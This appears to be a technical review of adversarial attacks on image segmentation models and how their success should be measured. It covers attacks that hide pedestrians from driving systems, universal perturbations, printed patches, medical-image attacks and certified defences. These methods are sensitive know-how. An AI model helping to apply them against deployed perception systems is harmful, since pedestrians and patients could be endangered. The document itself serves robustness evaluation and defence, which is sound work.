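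Untargeted PGD with cross-entropy fails on most images because pixels that are already wrong dominate the gradient. In the targeted attack, it comes second only to ALMA prox. The loss probably works there because the attacker minimizes it instead of maximizing it. Pixels that already have the target label then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and those that still have to change contribute most.

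Results for the other Cityscapes models show that the criterion can also change which model looks more robust. These are medians for ALMA prox, again in units of 1/255:

| Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| SegFormer, MiT-B0 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| SegFormer, MiT-B3 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| FCN, HRNetV2 | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| DeepLabV3, DDC-AT training | 0.81 | 3.64 |

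Among the four ordinary models, DeepLabV3+ is the easiest to push into arbitrary errors and the hardest to push towards the chosen street scene. The larger SegFormer needs a bigger perturbation than DeepLabV3+ for the untargeted attack, but one only a little over half the size for the targeted attack. DeepLabV3+ is therefore more vulnerable to an attacker who just wants to disable the system, while SegFormer is more vulnerable to one who wants the output to look like a normal street.

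The targeted attack needs two to five times the perturbation of the untargeted one on these ordinary models. On Pascal VOC, however, the untargeted attack needs more, with medians of 0.32/255 to 0.51/255, compared with 0.25/255 to 0.32/255 for the targeted attack. The target there is an all-background map, which most pixels already match before the attack.

The adversarial training method DDC-AT, which later bounded attacks broke at 8/255, roughly doubles or triples r(99%) in the untargeted case but leaves it below 1/255. This agrees with the bounded tests in the previous section, where DDC-AT helped only against very small perturbations.

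### When the attack fails

Rony and colleagues record a perturbation size of 255/255 whenever an attack fails to make 99% of pixels wrong. This is a natural penalty because it is the largest change a colour value can undergo, but it is also hundreds of times larger than a typical successful perturbation. A few failures can therefore greatly raise the averages in the first of these tables.

For FMN, for example, the median untargeted perturbation is 1.97/255, but the average is 96.57/255. FMN failed on about 35% of the images. Each failure counts as 255/255, so failures contribute about 89/255, more than nine tenths of the average. The average therefore mostly reflects the failure rate rather than the size of a typical perturbation.

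A smaller step size can therefore make an attack look better by the median and much worse by the average. When DAG attacks the larger SegFormer, switching from the larger step to the smaller one lowers the median from 8.83/255 to 8.59/255 but raises the average from 9.02/255 to 53.65/255. If the successful perturbations with the smaller step average about 9/255, the attack must have failed on roughly 18% of images. Rony and colleagues note that on SegFormer models DAG sometimes uses up its 500 iterations before enough pixels are wrong.

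The median hides failures when they affect fewer than half of the images and is 255 when they affect more, so a median of 255 means only that most attempts failed. Leaving out the failures would be worse, because an attack that succeeded only on the easiest images would then seem to find the smallest perturbations.

Halmosi and Jelasity count a failed attack as an infinite perturbation. This makes an average useless but doesn't affect the failure curve, which depends only on whether each image's perturbation is above or below a given size. The curve is therefore the best summary, and the median with the share of failures is a reasonable short form.

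### Why earlier estimates were so much higher

ALMA prox reduced the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ to 2.1% with a perturbation below 0.55/255 on every Cityscapes image. Rony and colleagues contrast this with the robustness that Arnab and colleagues had reported. In that earlier study, they write, models still had an mIoU of about 50% at 1/255, a perturbation nearly twice as large.

The 50% figure fits only one of the earlier models. PSPNet, the strongest of the six that Arnab and colleagues tested on Cityscapes, had an mIoU of 74.4% without an attack and kept 48.9% under one single-step gradient attack and 55.0% under another. The other five kept between 24% and 38% under the same attacks. The gap is still very large, but for most models it is smaller than the comparison implies.

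Most of the difference probably comes from the attacks. Even the iterative attacks in the earlier study took only two steps at 1/255, each as large as the whole permitted perturbation. PSPNet kept 40.2% and 46.1% under those attacks. ALMA prox takes 500 steps and adjusts each pixel's weight along the way.

The two studies also used different networks and image sizes, and Arnab and colleagues reduced the Cityscapes images to 1,024 by 512 pixels. But PSPNet is not unusually robust. When Halmosi and Jelasity used ALMA prox to attack a normally trained PSPNet on one randomly selected Cityscapes image, a perturbation of 0.0011, or 0.28/255, made the network misclassify 99.18% of the pixels.

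### Several error levels at once

Halmosi and Jelasity applied both kinds of test to six PSPNet models trained on Cityscapes. For the minimum-perturbation test, they ran ALMA prox, DAG and PDPGD on each image, aiming to make the model misclassify 99% of the pixels. They kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image and plotted failure curves for 99% and lower error levels.

The curves for their two best models cross. They trained one entirely on PGD attacks and the other on attacks that disturb both the output and the network's internal features. For most images, the PGD-trained model needs the larger perturbation before 99% of its labels are wrong. But a very small perturbation is enough on more of its images, so the other model withstands more attacks below 0.015 (3.8/255). Which model is more robust therefore depends on the attack size of concern, and a median alone would not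 show this.

Their bounded test gives similar results at a larger perturbation size. At a bound of 0.03, or 7.7/255, the PGD-trained model keeps an mIoU of 10.13% and the other model 9.60% under the worst of five attacks on each image. Without an attack, the PGD-trained model scores lower, at 42.47% against 54.88%.

The curves for lower error levels are looser bounds than the one for 99%. The researchers ran each attack with a target error level of 99%, then checked whether the perturbation it returned met the lower level. If an attack reached 99%, the 90% curve uses the same perturbation, although a smaller one would probably have been enough. The gap between the two curves therefore mainly reflects images on which an attack fell short of 99% but reached 90%. Estimating r(90%) properly requires running the attacks again with 90% as the target.

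The experiment also shows that using ALMA prox alone can overstate a model's robustness. On two models trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, one of them a DDC-AT model, ALMA prox failed to reach 99% on a significant share of images. It did reach 99% on the models trained only on attacked images, though sometimes with large perturbations. Using ALMA prox alone would therefore make the two models trained on mixed images look more robust on those images. But DAG, which is much weaker than ALMA prox on ordinary networks, was the most successful attack on these two models and showed that they are not robust.

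Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that training on a mixture distorts the gradients in a way that hampers ALMA prox more than DAG. The effect is not universal, because when Rony and colleagues tested ALMA prox on Cityscapes against a DDC-AT model with a different architecture, DeepLabV3, it needed an average perturbation of 1.01/255. A single failure among the 500 validation images would have added 0.51/255 to that average, so the attack very likely succeeded on all of them.

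### Newer bounded attacks on robust models

Croce and colleagues compared ALMA prox with their own bounded attacks using ALMA prox's criterion, the share of images on which an attack cannot make 99% of pixels wrong. They used 160 random Pascal VOC images and two versions of the tiny UPerNet model, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. ALMA prox ran for 500 iterations with its default settings, and the masked cross-entropy attack ran for 300.

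On the ordinary model, the attacks did about equally well, with SEA slightly ahead at most perturbation sizes. But on the adversarially trained model at 32/255, masked cross-entropy reached the 99% threshold on every image, while ALMA prox failed to reach it on 77% of them. The plots in Croce's published supplement cover sizes from 0.25/255 to 2/255 for the ordinary model and from 6/255 to 80/255 for the adversarially trained one, which suggests how much the two differ in robustness.

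An evaluator who used only ALMA prox would have concluded that most of these images need a perturbation larger than 32/255. The default settings may be partly responsible, since Rony and colleagues developed the attack mainly on ordinary models, where it has to make very small adjustments. It might do better on robust models with larger steps or more iterations.

The comparison also helps explain PGD's poor results in the earlier table. Rony and colleagues gave PGD 40 iterations at each size and a loss poorly suited to untargeted segmentation attacks. With a better loss and 300 iterations, a bounded attack matches ALMA prox on an ordinary model and beats it on a robust one. How well an attack estimates r(ν) seems to depend more on its loss and search method than on whether it is formulated as a bounded or a minimum-perturbation attack.

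The 99% threshold is also lenient on the robust model. At 12/255, SEA already makes 72% of the model's labels wrong on average, so the model is of little use long before the attack counts as a success.

### Smaller than a step of colour

An 8-bit image file cannot store a perturbation of 0.24/255, because saving the image rounds every colour value back to the original. Arnab and colleagues observed this at 0.25/255, although every network lost at least 9% of its IoU when given the unrounded values.

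Changes of more than half a step don't disappear when the image is saved. With a perturbation of 0.67/255, some values move up or down by a full step and others return to where they were. The saved perturbation then has a norm of 1/255 and a somewhat different pattern, and one would have to test whether it still works. If images have to be 8-bit files, r(ν) can only be a whole number of steps, and the smallest possible perturbation is 1/255. A difference like the one between 0.24/255 and 0.40/255 could then vanish. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that neither their attack nor the ones they compared it with produce valid 8-bit images.

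A small r(ν) means that a harmful pattern exists close to the image, not that ordinary noise of that size would do damage. Rounding a scene to 8 bits changes each colour value by up to half a step, so every photograph already contains errors larger than 0.24/255. Models cope well with these errors because the errors have no particular pattern. Xie and colleagues showed how much the pattern matters by shuffling the rows and columns of their perturbations. The changes were as large as before, but one network's mIoU was 65.47%, almost the same as its 65.49% without an attack.

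The other end of the scale is the point where people notice the perturbation. Halmosi and Jelasity put it at about 0.015, or 3.8/255. Arnab and colleagues mention 4/255 in one place and, for images on a screen, about 8/255 in another. These are rules of thumb, and the true limit surely varies with the image, the display and the pattern. For example, a faint texture is easier to see in a clear sky than in foliage.

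By any of these estimates, the perturbations that ALMA prox finds for ordinary models are far too small to see. Masked cross-entropy defeats the adversarially trained model on every image at 32/255, which is far above the threshold of visibility. DAG's median of about 6/255 lies between the estimates, so DAG's results alone would not show whether a 99% attack on an ordinary Cityscapes model has to be visible.

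### The norm and the size of the image

All of these sizes are ℓ∞ norms. Another common measure, the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image with n colour values, a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of ε has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√n, which it reaches if every value changes by the full ε.

| Image | Colour values n | Largest ℓ2 norm at ε = 0.24/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 pixels, common in image classification | 150,528 | 0.37 |
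| 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, full-size Cityscapes | 6,291,456 | 2.36 |

The same change per colour value thus gives an ℓ2 norm more than six times as large on the Cityscapes image. An ℓ2 norm of 0.37 spread evenly over that image would change each value by only 0.04/255. The ℓ2 norm is therefore a poor way to compare the robustness of a classifier with that of a segmentation model unless the images have the same size.

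Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring "perceptibility", the square root of the mean squared change per pixel, which doesn't grow with the number of pixels. For DAG against one of their networks on Pascal VOC, it is 0.0029. Since each pixel has three colour values, this corresponds to a typical change of about 0.43/255 per value.

That is far below the ℓ∞ norms of 5/255 to 9/255 that Rony and colleagues typically found for DAG on the same dataset. The networks and stopping rules differ, but the main reason is probably that DAG changes a few colour values a lot and most very little. ALMA prox spreads its perturbation more evenly because it cuts down the largest changes at every iteration. Its typical change per value on Pascal VOC can't exceed its ℓ∞ norm, which has medians of 0.32/255 to 0.51/255. The two attacks may therefore be much closer in average change than in ℓ∞ norm.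 A large part of ALMA prox's advantage could come from minimising the ℓ∞ norm, which is also the measure the researchers use to compare the attacks.

An ℓ∞ norm means the same change per colour value at any resolution, but r(ν) can still depend on image size. On a larger image the attacker can change more colour values for each object, so a smaller change to each may be enough. Rony and colleagues tested the ordinary Cityscapes models on full-size images and the DDC-AT model on images of half the width and height. Some of the difference between 0.24/255 and 0.81/255 may therefore come from the resolution rather than the training.

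## What the wrong output means

A success threshold or an mIoU score measures how many labels are wrong, but not whether the resulting map is plausible. In one example from Rony and colleagues, an untargeted attack makes a model label a Pascal VOC photograph as TV monitor, person and chair, with more than 99% of pixels wrong. They point out that a system could easily filter out such unrealistic maps. For example, a car's software might reject any map with sky below the road and slow down until the next frame.

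A much smaller error can pass the same check. If the map shows clear road where a pedestrian is standing, it looks like an ordinary street and the car has no reason to slow down. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) sorts errors of this sort into four kinds. The paper is about backdoors, which are weaknesses that an attacker plants in a model during training, but the same kinds of error can come from a perturbation:

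- object to object, such as a pedestrian labelled as a vehicle;
- object to background, such as a vehicle labelled as road, which removes it from the map;
- background to object, such as vehicles on an empty road;
- background to background, such as a sidewalk labelled as drivable road.

"Background" here means road, sky, vegetation and the like, not the catch-all class of Pascal VOC.

### Hiding one class and keeping the rest

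Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, tried to make a model miss every person in a street scene without disturbing anything else. They ran the model on the clean image and collected the set P of pixels that it labelled "person". The target map is then

- tᵢ = the clean prediction at pixel i, if i is outside P;
- tᵢ = the clean prediction at the nearest pixel outside P, if i is in P.

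A pedestrian's head in front of a wall is labeled wall, and the feet are labeled sidewalk. The target comes from the model's prediction rather than the annotators' labels because the attack aims to change what the model would otherwise output. The attack is a targeted version of the PGD loop.

Fischer and colleagues score the result by the share of pixels in P that are no longer labelled "person" and the share of pixels outside P that keep their label. On Cityscapes images reduced to half their width and height, a perturbation of about 10/255 removed the "person" label from over 85% of the person pixels and left the labels of over 97% of the other pixels unchanged. When they kept only the part of the perturbation that lay on the people, most person pixels in their example image still lost that label, so the changes on the people seem to matter most.

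A single match rate would not work here because a lone pedestrian covers so little of the image that the clean prediction could already pass a targeted criterion at ν = 99%.

Both rates can still overstate an attack's success. If 3% of the other pixels change, that is up to 15,700 pixels at this image size, enough to cover about 13 pedestrians of the size used earlier. The first rate also counts any label except "person" as a success. Cityscapes has a separate class for riders, so a pedestrian relabelled as a rider counts as hidden, even though a car would presumably brake for either. Counting only the pixels that match the target would be stricter.

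### One perturbation for every image

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, call an attack inconspicuous if it doesn't make the people monitoring the system suspicious. The change to the image has to be subtle, and the label map has to look mostly as a person would expect for that scene. They aimed to do this with a universal perturbation, a single δ that works on images the attacker has never seen. To find one, they averaged the gradient over many training images at each step.

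Their first target is a fixed scene. A burglar could use it against a surveillance camera that never moves, by making the system output the map of the empty shop throughout the robbery. Cityscapes has no fixed cameras, so Metzen and colleagues tried something harder and made the model output one arbitrarily chosen street map for every image. Their success rate is the share of pixels that match this map:

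| Perturbation size | Match with the target on unseen images |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.9% |
| 5/255 | 80.3% |
| 10/255 | 91.0% |
| 20/255 | 96.3% |

These rates need a baseline, because two street scenes match on many pixels without any attack. Maag and Fischer's scores with similar targets suggest that roughly half the pixels would match. The 60.9% at 2/255 may therefore be only a little above the baseline, but the attack clearly raised the rate to 91.0% at 10/255.

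At 20/255 the perturbation shows the outline of the target scene. Buildings and fences, for example, appear as mostly horizontal and vertical edges. When Metzen and colleagues gave the network the perturbation alone, it predicted something very like the target map. They suggest that the attack exploits networks' normally useful ability to recognise objects at low contrast. A person looking at the attacked photograph still mainly sees the original street.

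The second target removes pedestrians, using the same nearest-neighbour rule as Fischer's group. People cover few pixels, so a plain average of the losses mostly rewards the attacker for leaving the background alone. Metzen and colleagues therefore multiply the loss at person pixels by ω and the loss elsewhere by 1 − ω. If people fill 1% of an image, ω = 0.9999 raises their share of the total weight from 1% to 99%. At 10/255, on unseen images, the weight moves the two rates in opposite directions:

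| Weight ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

An evaluator who wants at least 90% of pedestrian pixels hidden would accept only the last row, and one who wants at least 90% of the background preserved would accept only the first three, so no row meets both requirements. Perturbations computed separately for each image achieve both aims almost perfectly, so the conflict comes largely from using one perturbation for all images.

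The evaluator has to set a minimum for each of the two rates to decide whether an attack succeeded. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* gives a definition that allows this. It uses any performance measure h and any degradation objective κ, which returns 1 if the damage to h is what the attacker wanted and 0 if not. The robustness radius is the smallest perturbation for which κ returns 1. The r(ν) of the previous section is the special case in which κ requires a share ν of the pixels to be wrong. Another valid objective would be "at least 90% of pedestrian pixels hidden and at least 99% of the others preserved", which would give the same model a different radius.

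Even the last row of the table does not meet the researchers' own definition. They admit that the predicted maps are patchy enough that a person who looked closely would probably become suspicious.

A perturbation that succeeds on another model under an untargeted criterion can fail when a particular output is required. Metzen and colleagues computed the fixed-scene perturbation for one network, FCN-8s, and then applied it to PSPNet. PSPNet's IoU with the ground truth fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, which would count as a success under most untargeted criteria. But its IoU with the target scene was only 9.5%, so the perturbation did not produce the street scene the attacker wanted.

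### Designing a target map

Setting a target that erases a class means choosing which class to erase, and Rony and colleagues say there is no clear general answer. They instead chose a single target for each dataset. For Pascal VOC, the target is background at every pixel, so a successful attack produces a segmentation with no objects.

Cityscapes has no such class. Rony and colleagues found the most common label at each pixel position across the training set, which gave a natural-looking but ragged street. They then drew a smoother version by hand, since real label maps have less fine detail. The hand-drawn map contains road, sidewalk, cars, buildings, vegetation, sky and some unlabeled pixels.

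This construction tends to remove rare objects, because a pedestrian or traffic light is seldom the most common label at any position. The target is therefore both dangerous and plausible as a street, though not necessarily as the street in front of the camera. If the real road bends left and the target shows it running straight, a check against previous frames or a stored map might expose the attack. A class-erasing target keeps the real layout, so it would be harder to catch this way.

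A targeted attack can need either a larger or a smaller perturbation than an untargeted one. If the target differs from the correct label at every pixel, matching it on 99% of pixels also makes at least 99% of pixels wrong, so the smallest untargeted perturbation can't be larger than the smallest targeted one. This argument fails if the target agrees with the correct labels at some pixels.

One difference between attack goals is how many labels have to change. The all-background target leaves most of a typical Pascal VOC label map unchanged, while an untargeted attack at ν = 99% has to change nearly all of it. A target equal to the clean prediction needs no perturbation.

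The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on how far each pixel is from the label it needs. If a road pixel scores 5 for road, 3 for car and 1 for building, an untargeted attacker only has to close the gap of 2 between road and car. If the target label is building, the gap is 4, and the attacker must also keep car from scoring highest. Pixels that already match the target have to keep their labels while the perturbation changes their neighbours.

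On Pascal VOC the first effect is stronger, and Rony's group needed smaller perturbations for the targeted attack than for the untargeted one. On Cityscapes, where the target specifies a particular class for each labelled pixel, the targeted attack needed larger ones. Neither result shows that meaningful errors are in general easier or harder to cause than meaningless ones.

### Pedestrians that vanish, appear or move

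*Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (Chen, Wang and Crandall, 2022) extends the two-number criterion to objects that aren't there. It defines three attacks on people and riders in street scenes. The first makes them vanish into their surroundings, the second adds the outline of a person from elsewhere, and the third does both, so a person seems to be in a different place.

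For the vanishing attack, the target at each pixel is the model's second choice in the clean prediction. This is faster than searching for neighbours and usually gives a reasonable map. A neural network, the generator, then looks at each image and outputs a perturbation of at most 10/255. Each cell below gives the share of targeted pixels that changed as planned, then the share of other pixels that kept their label:

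| Attack | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanish | 74.7% / 91.4% | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.4% / 96.4% |
| Add | 91.3% / 92.8% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 78.7% / 88.6% |
| Move | 67.7% / 88.7% | 66.5% / 90.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

Adding people was easier than removing them on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because an added person doesn't have to fit the context, whereas the area left by a removed person has to blend into it. Moving a person was hardest on all three, as expected, since it combines both tasks.

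The figures depend heavily on the attacker's generator. A generator about 50 times as large raised the share of pixels that vanished as planned to 96% or more on every dataset, so a success rate of 75% doesn't show that the other quarter of the person pixels were safe. The comparison reports only the share that vanished, so the larger generator may also have disturbed more of the background.

In one example, the pixels of the vanished people are labeled as building, car, sidewalk and road. If a car uses this map to decide where it can drive, a pedestrian labeled as road appears to be drivable space, while one labeled as a car is still an obstacle, though the system expects it to move differently. The manipulated rate counts both errors equally as successes.

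### Plausible outlines in medical images

A medical segmentation model often has only two labels, such as "lesion" and "not lesion". Making every pixel wrong would swap them and produce a solid block with a lesion-shaped hole, which no doctor would accept. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) make this objection to DAG in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, writing that its outputs immediately give away the tampering.

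Their own attack takes its target from the annotated outline of another image in the same dataset, so the shape is always realistic. At each step, it computes the gradient only from pixels that don't yet match the target. It also increases the step size as the match improves, because fewer pixels are then pushing on the image. They averaged their results over 1,000 attacks on each of two tasks:

| Task | Version of the attack | IoU with the target | Pixels matching | ℓ∞ norm |
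|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic disc in the eye | gradient from all pixels | 47% | 94% | 0.22 |
| Optic disc in the eye | full method | 97% | 99% | 0.17 |
| Skin lesion | gradient from all pixels | 43% | 88% | 0.24 |
| Skin lesion | full method | 89% | 98% | 0.16 |

The first row is a good reason to measure the target's shape by IoU. Most of the image was background in both the prediction and the target, so the attack matched 94% of pixels even though its IoU was below 50%.

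Ozbulak and colleagues describe the perturbations as mostly invisible. Their ℓ∞ norms correspond to about 41/255 and 43/255, far above the usual estimates of what people notice. But the norm records only the largest change, and most changes may be much smaller. A borrowed outline has a weakness similar to the Cityscapes target's. Its shape is believable, but it may lie beside the lesion the doctor can see in the photograph. The outline would be most dangerous in a system that passes it on automatically.

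More recent medical studies mostly score the loss of overlap and don't require a plausible output. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) treats falling IoU and Dice scores on three datasets as evidence that its attacks succeeded. The Dice score is another measure of overlap:

Dice = 2 · |prediction ∩ truth| / (|prediction| + |truth|).

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, use it too. Their model has a mean Dice score of 0.76 before any attack. One of their two attacks adds noise along the nodule's boundary, and the other disturbs the image's frequency components.

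Two errors with the same Dice score can mislead a doctor in opposite directions. Suppose a nodule covers 1,000 pixels. A predicted outline that contains only 600 of them, and nothing else, scores 0.75. An outline that contains all 1,000 and another 667 around them also scores 0.75. If the doctor uses the outline to measure the nodule's area, the first result is 40% too small and the second is 67% too large. To judge an attack's success by its effect on diagnosis, a study would have to examine how the error changes the measured size and the decision based on it.

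*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) uses a success criterion closer to its model's purpose. A model observer is a program that looks for a target in CT images so that researchers can compare scanner settings, rather than to diagnose patients. The attack succeeds if the program can no longer do this job, either because it doesn't recognise the target or because it locates it incorrectly. A visually imperceptible perturbation with ε = 0.01 was enough to cause misclassification.

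### From the label map to the road

Researchers have traced the consequences further in driving. The simplest way is to interpret the wrong segmentation map. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025), which studies electromagnetic interference with a camera, identifies two errors in the predicted drivable area. The model may mark the oncoming lane as drivable, or the drivable area may shrink sharply. Both errors are easy to connect to a hazard, but interpreting the map doesn't establish what a car would do.

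We can partly judge what a wrong output means by its effect on the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, attack a model that draws lane dividers and road boundaries as lines seen from above. Their method, MIRAGE, looks for changes such as shadows or wet patches that mislead this model. Attacks meant to remove boundaries suppressed 57.7% of the boundary detections and corrupted 96% of the planned paths. When MIRAGE instead tried to add boundaries, it caused an average of 1.88 false detections per scene, and the planner stopped for no reason in 33% of cases.

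In these results, errors in somewhat more than half of the detections affect nearly every path. But *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites an earlier finding that attacks can cause more than 70% of objects to be missed without affecting the complete system.

According to the 2026 paper, that system also included tracking, planning and control. If a detector loses a car for a few frames, tracking may fill the gap. The error rate of one component is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which it can overstate or understate.

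A recorded drive is also limited because the car in it can't react. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) therefore reproduces its attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the victim car perceives, plans and acts at every frame. The attacker falsifies data that vehicles share with one another. One attack caused unwarranted braking on 9 of 12 roads and cut the victim's speed by an average of 52% within a second. The other made the victim perceive a stopped vehicle as outside the lane. In 4 of 10 cases the victim braked late, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5.

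Simulated drives also need a score. *AD$^2$* (2026) uses

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty,

where the penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A car that stops safely halfway scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An evaluator who sees only the driving score can't tell a fatal attack from a nuisance, so the collisions need a column of their own.

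*Off the Rails* shows why even a task-level success rate needs a control.

In tests on one recorded drive, *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for its adversarial patch against all four driving planners. But a patch with a random texture also scored 100% on one planner without changing that planner's collision rate, so collisions are the more informative measure here. The adversarial patch doubled the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3% and raised that of a third from 8.3% to 25.0%. These percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so they may be based on as few as 12 cases and two extra collisions per planner.

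### When the correct labels change too

An attack exposes a mistake only if the correct labels stay the same. If the attacker paints over a stop sign until nobody can read it, a model that misses the sign has made no error. Small ℓ∞ perturbations satisfy this condition almost automatically, which is one reason for bounding them, but large ones may not. In the CT study, performance collapsed at ε of about 0.2 and above, where the image was severely distorted. A human reader might also have missed the target, so failures at that size are weak evidence of poor adversarial robustness.

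MIRAGE does not limit how much pixels can change, so it needs another way to keep the original labels correct. It uses an image generator to alter the real photograph, with the true road layout as a condition that the new image should satisfy. Two vision-language models judged 80–84% of MIRAGE's images to look real, compared with 28–52% of images attacked with PGD and at most 9% of those with an adversarial patch.

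However, a generated street can look real and still have its kerb in a slightly different place, in which case the original labels no longer fit. The condition on the layout makes this less likely, but checking directly would mean having people mark the boundaries in the changed images and comparing their answers with the original labels. The labels are also in doubt when Wang, Song and colleagues copy the patterns onto a closed road in chalk. If a chalk line also looks like a road marking to a human driver, predicting one is not clearly an error.

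### Pixels under a patch

A printed patch is a more practical attack than a faint perturbation of the whole image. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that a perturbation made for one image stops working when the angle or the light changes, while an attacker can print a patch and place it in the scene. But the patch is a real object, so the correct labels change wherever it covers something else.

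Suppose someone pastes a 600-by-300-pixel patch over a stretch of road in the middle of a full-size Cityscapes image, covering 8.6% of the pixels. A model that labels the patch as something other than "road" and everything else correctly has made no mistakes, but its APSR measured against the original label map is 8.6%.

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, leave the patch pixels out of the loss, so that the attack concentrates on the rest of the image. Within the rest, they treat correct and wrong pixels separately. If N is the set of all pixels, Ñ the patch and Υ the pixels outside the patch that are still correct, the gradient is

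γ · (normalised gradient from Υ) + (1 − γ) · (normalised gradient from the wrong pixels outside the patch), with γ = |Υ| / |N \ Ñ|.

The attack thus starts by flipping correct pixels and shifts towards keeping the wrong ones wrong as their number grows.

They also test a random patch of the same size as a control. These are mIoU scores on Cityscapes for the largest patch, 600 by 300 pixels. The robust patch is one that they trained to work at varying positions and sizes:

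| Model | No patch | Random patch | Robust patch | Patch for one fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| PSPNet | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The robust patch lowers ICNet's score by 40 points, but a random patch lowers it by 18. Without the random patch as a control, an evaluator would attribute all 40 points to the attack. Some of the 18 points may come from the patch area itself, since Nesti and colleagues say they exclude that area from the loss but don't say whether they exclude it from the scores.

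Leaving out the patch's pixels is right when the patch covers something unrelated, but not when it is on a pedestrian's jacket. Those pixels still show a person and are the ones that matter, so they should count, with "person" as the correct label. The correct label also stays the same when the patch hangs on an existing billboard, whatever the billboard shows.

Nesti's group tested patches on billboards in CARLA, where the effects were far smaller. At the first of three locations, BiSeNet scored 0.44 with a random patch and 0.31 with a patch optimised for that billboard. At the third, the scores were 0.47 and 0.45. The patches trained for one fixed position, which had been the strongest on Cityscapes, had almost no effect in the simulator.

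Finally, they printed a patch as a one-by-two-metre poster and photographed it from a car. It changed a sizeable area of ICNet's label map, but only near the poster, and the effect weakened with distance. A random poster did not change a sizeable area. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian across the street would need the wrong labels to appear where the pedestrian is, so a success criterion for patches should include how far from the patch the errors reach.

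## Guarantees: how many pixels no attack can change

An attack that misses the worst perturbation makes a model look more robust than it is. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation up to a stated size can change a prediction, or change more than a stated part of it.

Suppose a certificate guarantees that a share c of the counted pixels stays correct under every perturbation of size up to ε. The APSR then cannot exceed 1 − c, so an attack at threshold ν is impossible within ε if

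c > 1 − ν.

Guaranteeing just over 1% of the pixels is therefore enough to rule out every attack at ν = 99%, while ruling out an attack that makes 10% of the pixels wrong requires guaranteeing more than 90% of them. Reporting c is more informative than reporting only whether attacks are ruled out at one threshold.

### A vote over noisy copies

Exact proofs work only for small networks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* notes that the leading verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. For larger ones, the main method is randomized smoothing, which Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted to segmentation under the name SegCertify. It certifies a smoothed version of the network, which labels each pixel by a vote:

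1. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of 10 copies of the image and segment them. The most frequent label at each pixel becomes the candidate.
2. Segment another 100 noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Test whether the candidate's share of the vote would exceed a threshold τ if the number of copies were unlimited.
4. Output the candidate where the test succeeds, and abstain elsewhere.

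An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts all the noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with the noise, the shifted copies look much like the original ones and the vote can't change much. A vote share of p can fall no lower than

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A label that starts above τ therefore keeps its majority as long as

‖δ‖₂ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75 give a radius R of 0.17. A perturbation of norm 0.1 can't lower a vote share of 75% below 61%.

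At 61% the label still has a majority, but a model that abstains below 75% would now abstain. The theorem in the SegCertify paper states that the abstaining model's output stays the same, which is more than the proof supports. An attack within R can't replace a certified label with a different one, but it may be able to make the model abstain.

### Two million tests at once

Fischer, Baader and Vechev first considered two simpler approaches, treating the whole label map as one class and giving the image the smallest certified radius of any of its pixels. Both fail because a single unstable pixel prevents a useful guarantee for the whole image. Abstaining at such pixels solves this problem, but testing so many pixels raises the chance that at least one is wrongly certified.

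Each pixel's test can issue a false certificate by chance. If that chance is 0.1% at every pixel, a full-size Cityscapes image could contain about 2,100 false certificates. SegCertify keeps the chance of even one in the whole image below 0.1%. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.1% by the number of pixels, leaving about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, the correction raises the number of votes a pixel's candidate needs from 89 to 98 in a full-size image.

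SegCertify uses the Holm correction, which never certifies fewer pixels than Bonferroni. The correction sorts the pixels from strongest evidence to weakest. It tests the first against the permitted chance of error divided by N, the second against that chance divided by N − 1, and so on, stopping at the first pixel that fails. On Cityscapes, Holm certified at most about two percentage points more of the pixels than Bonferroni.

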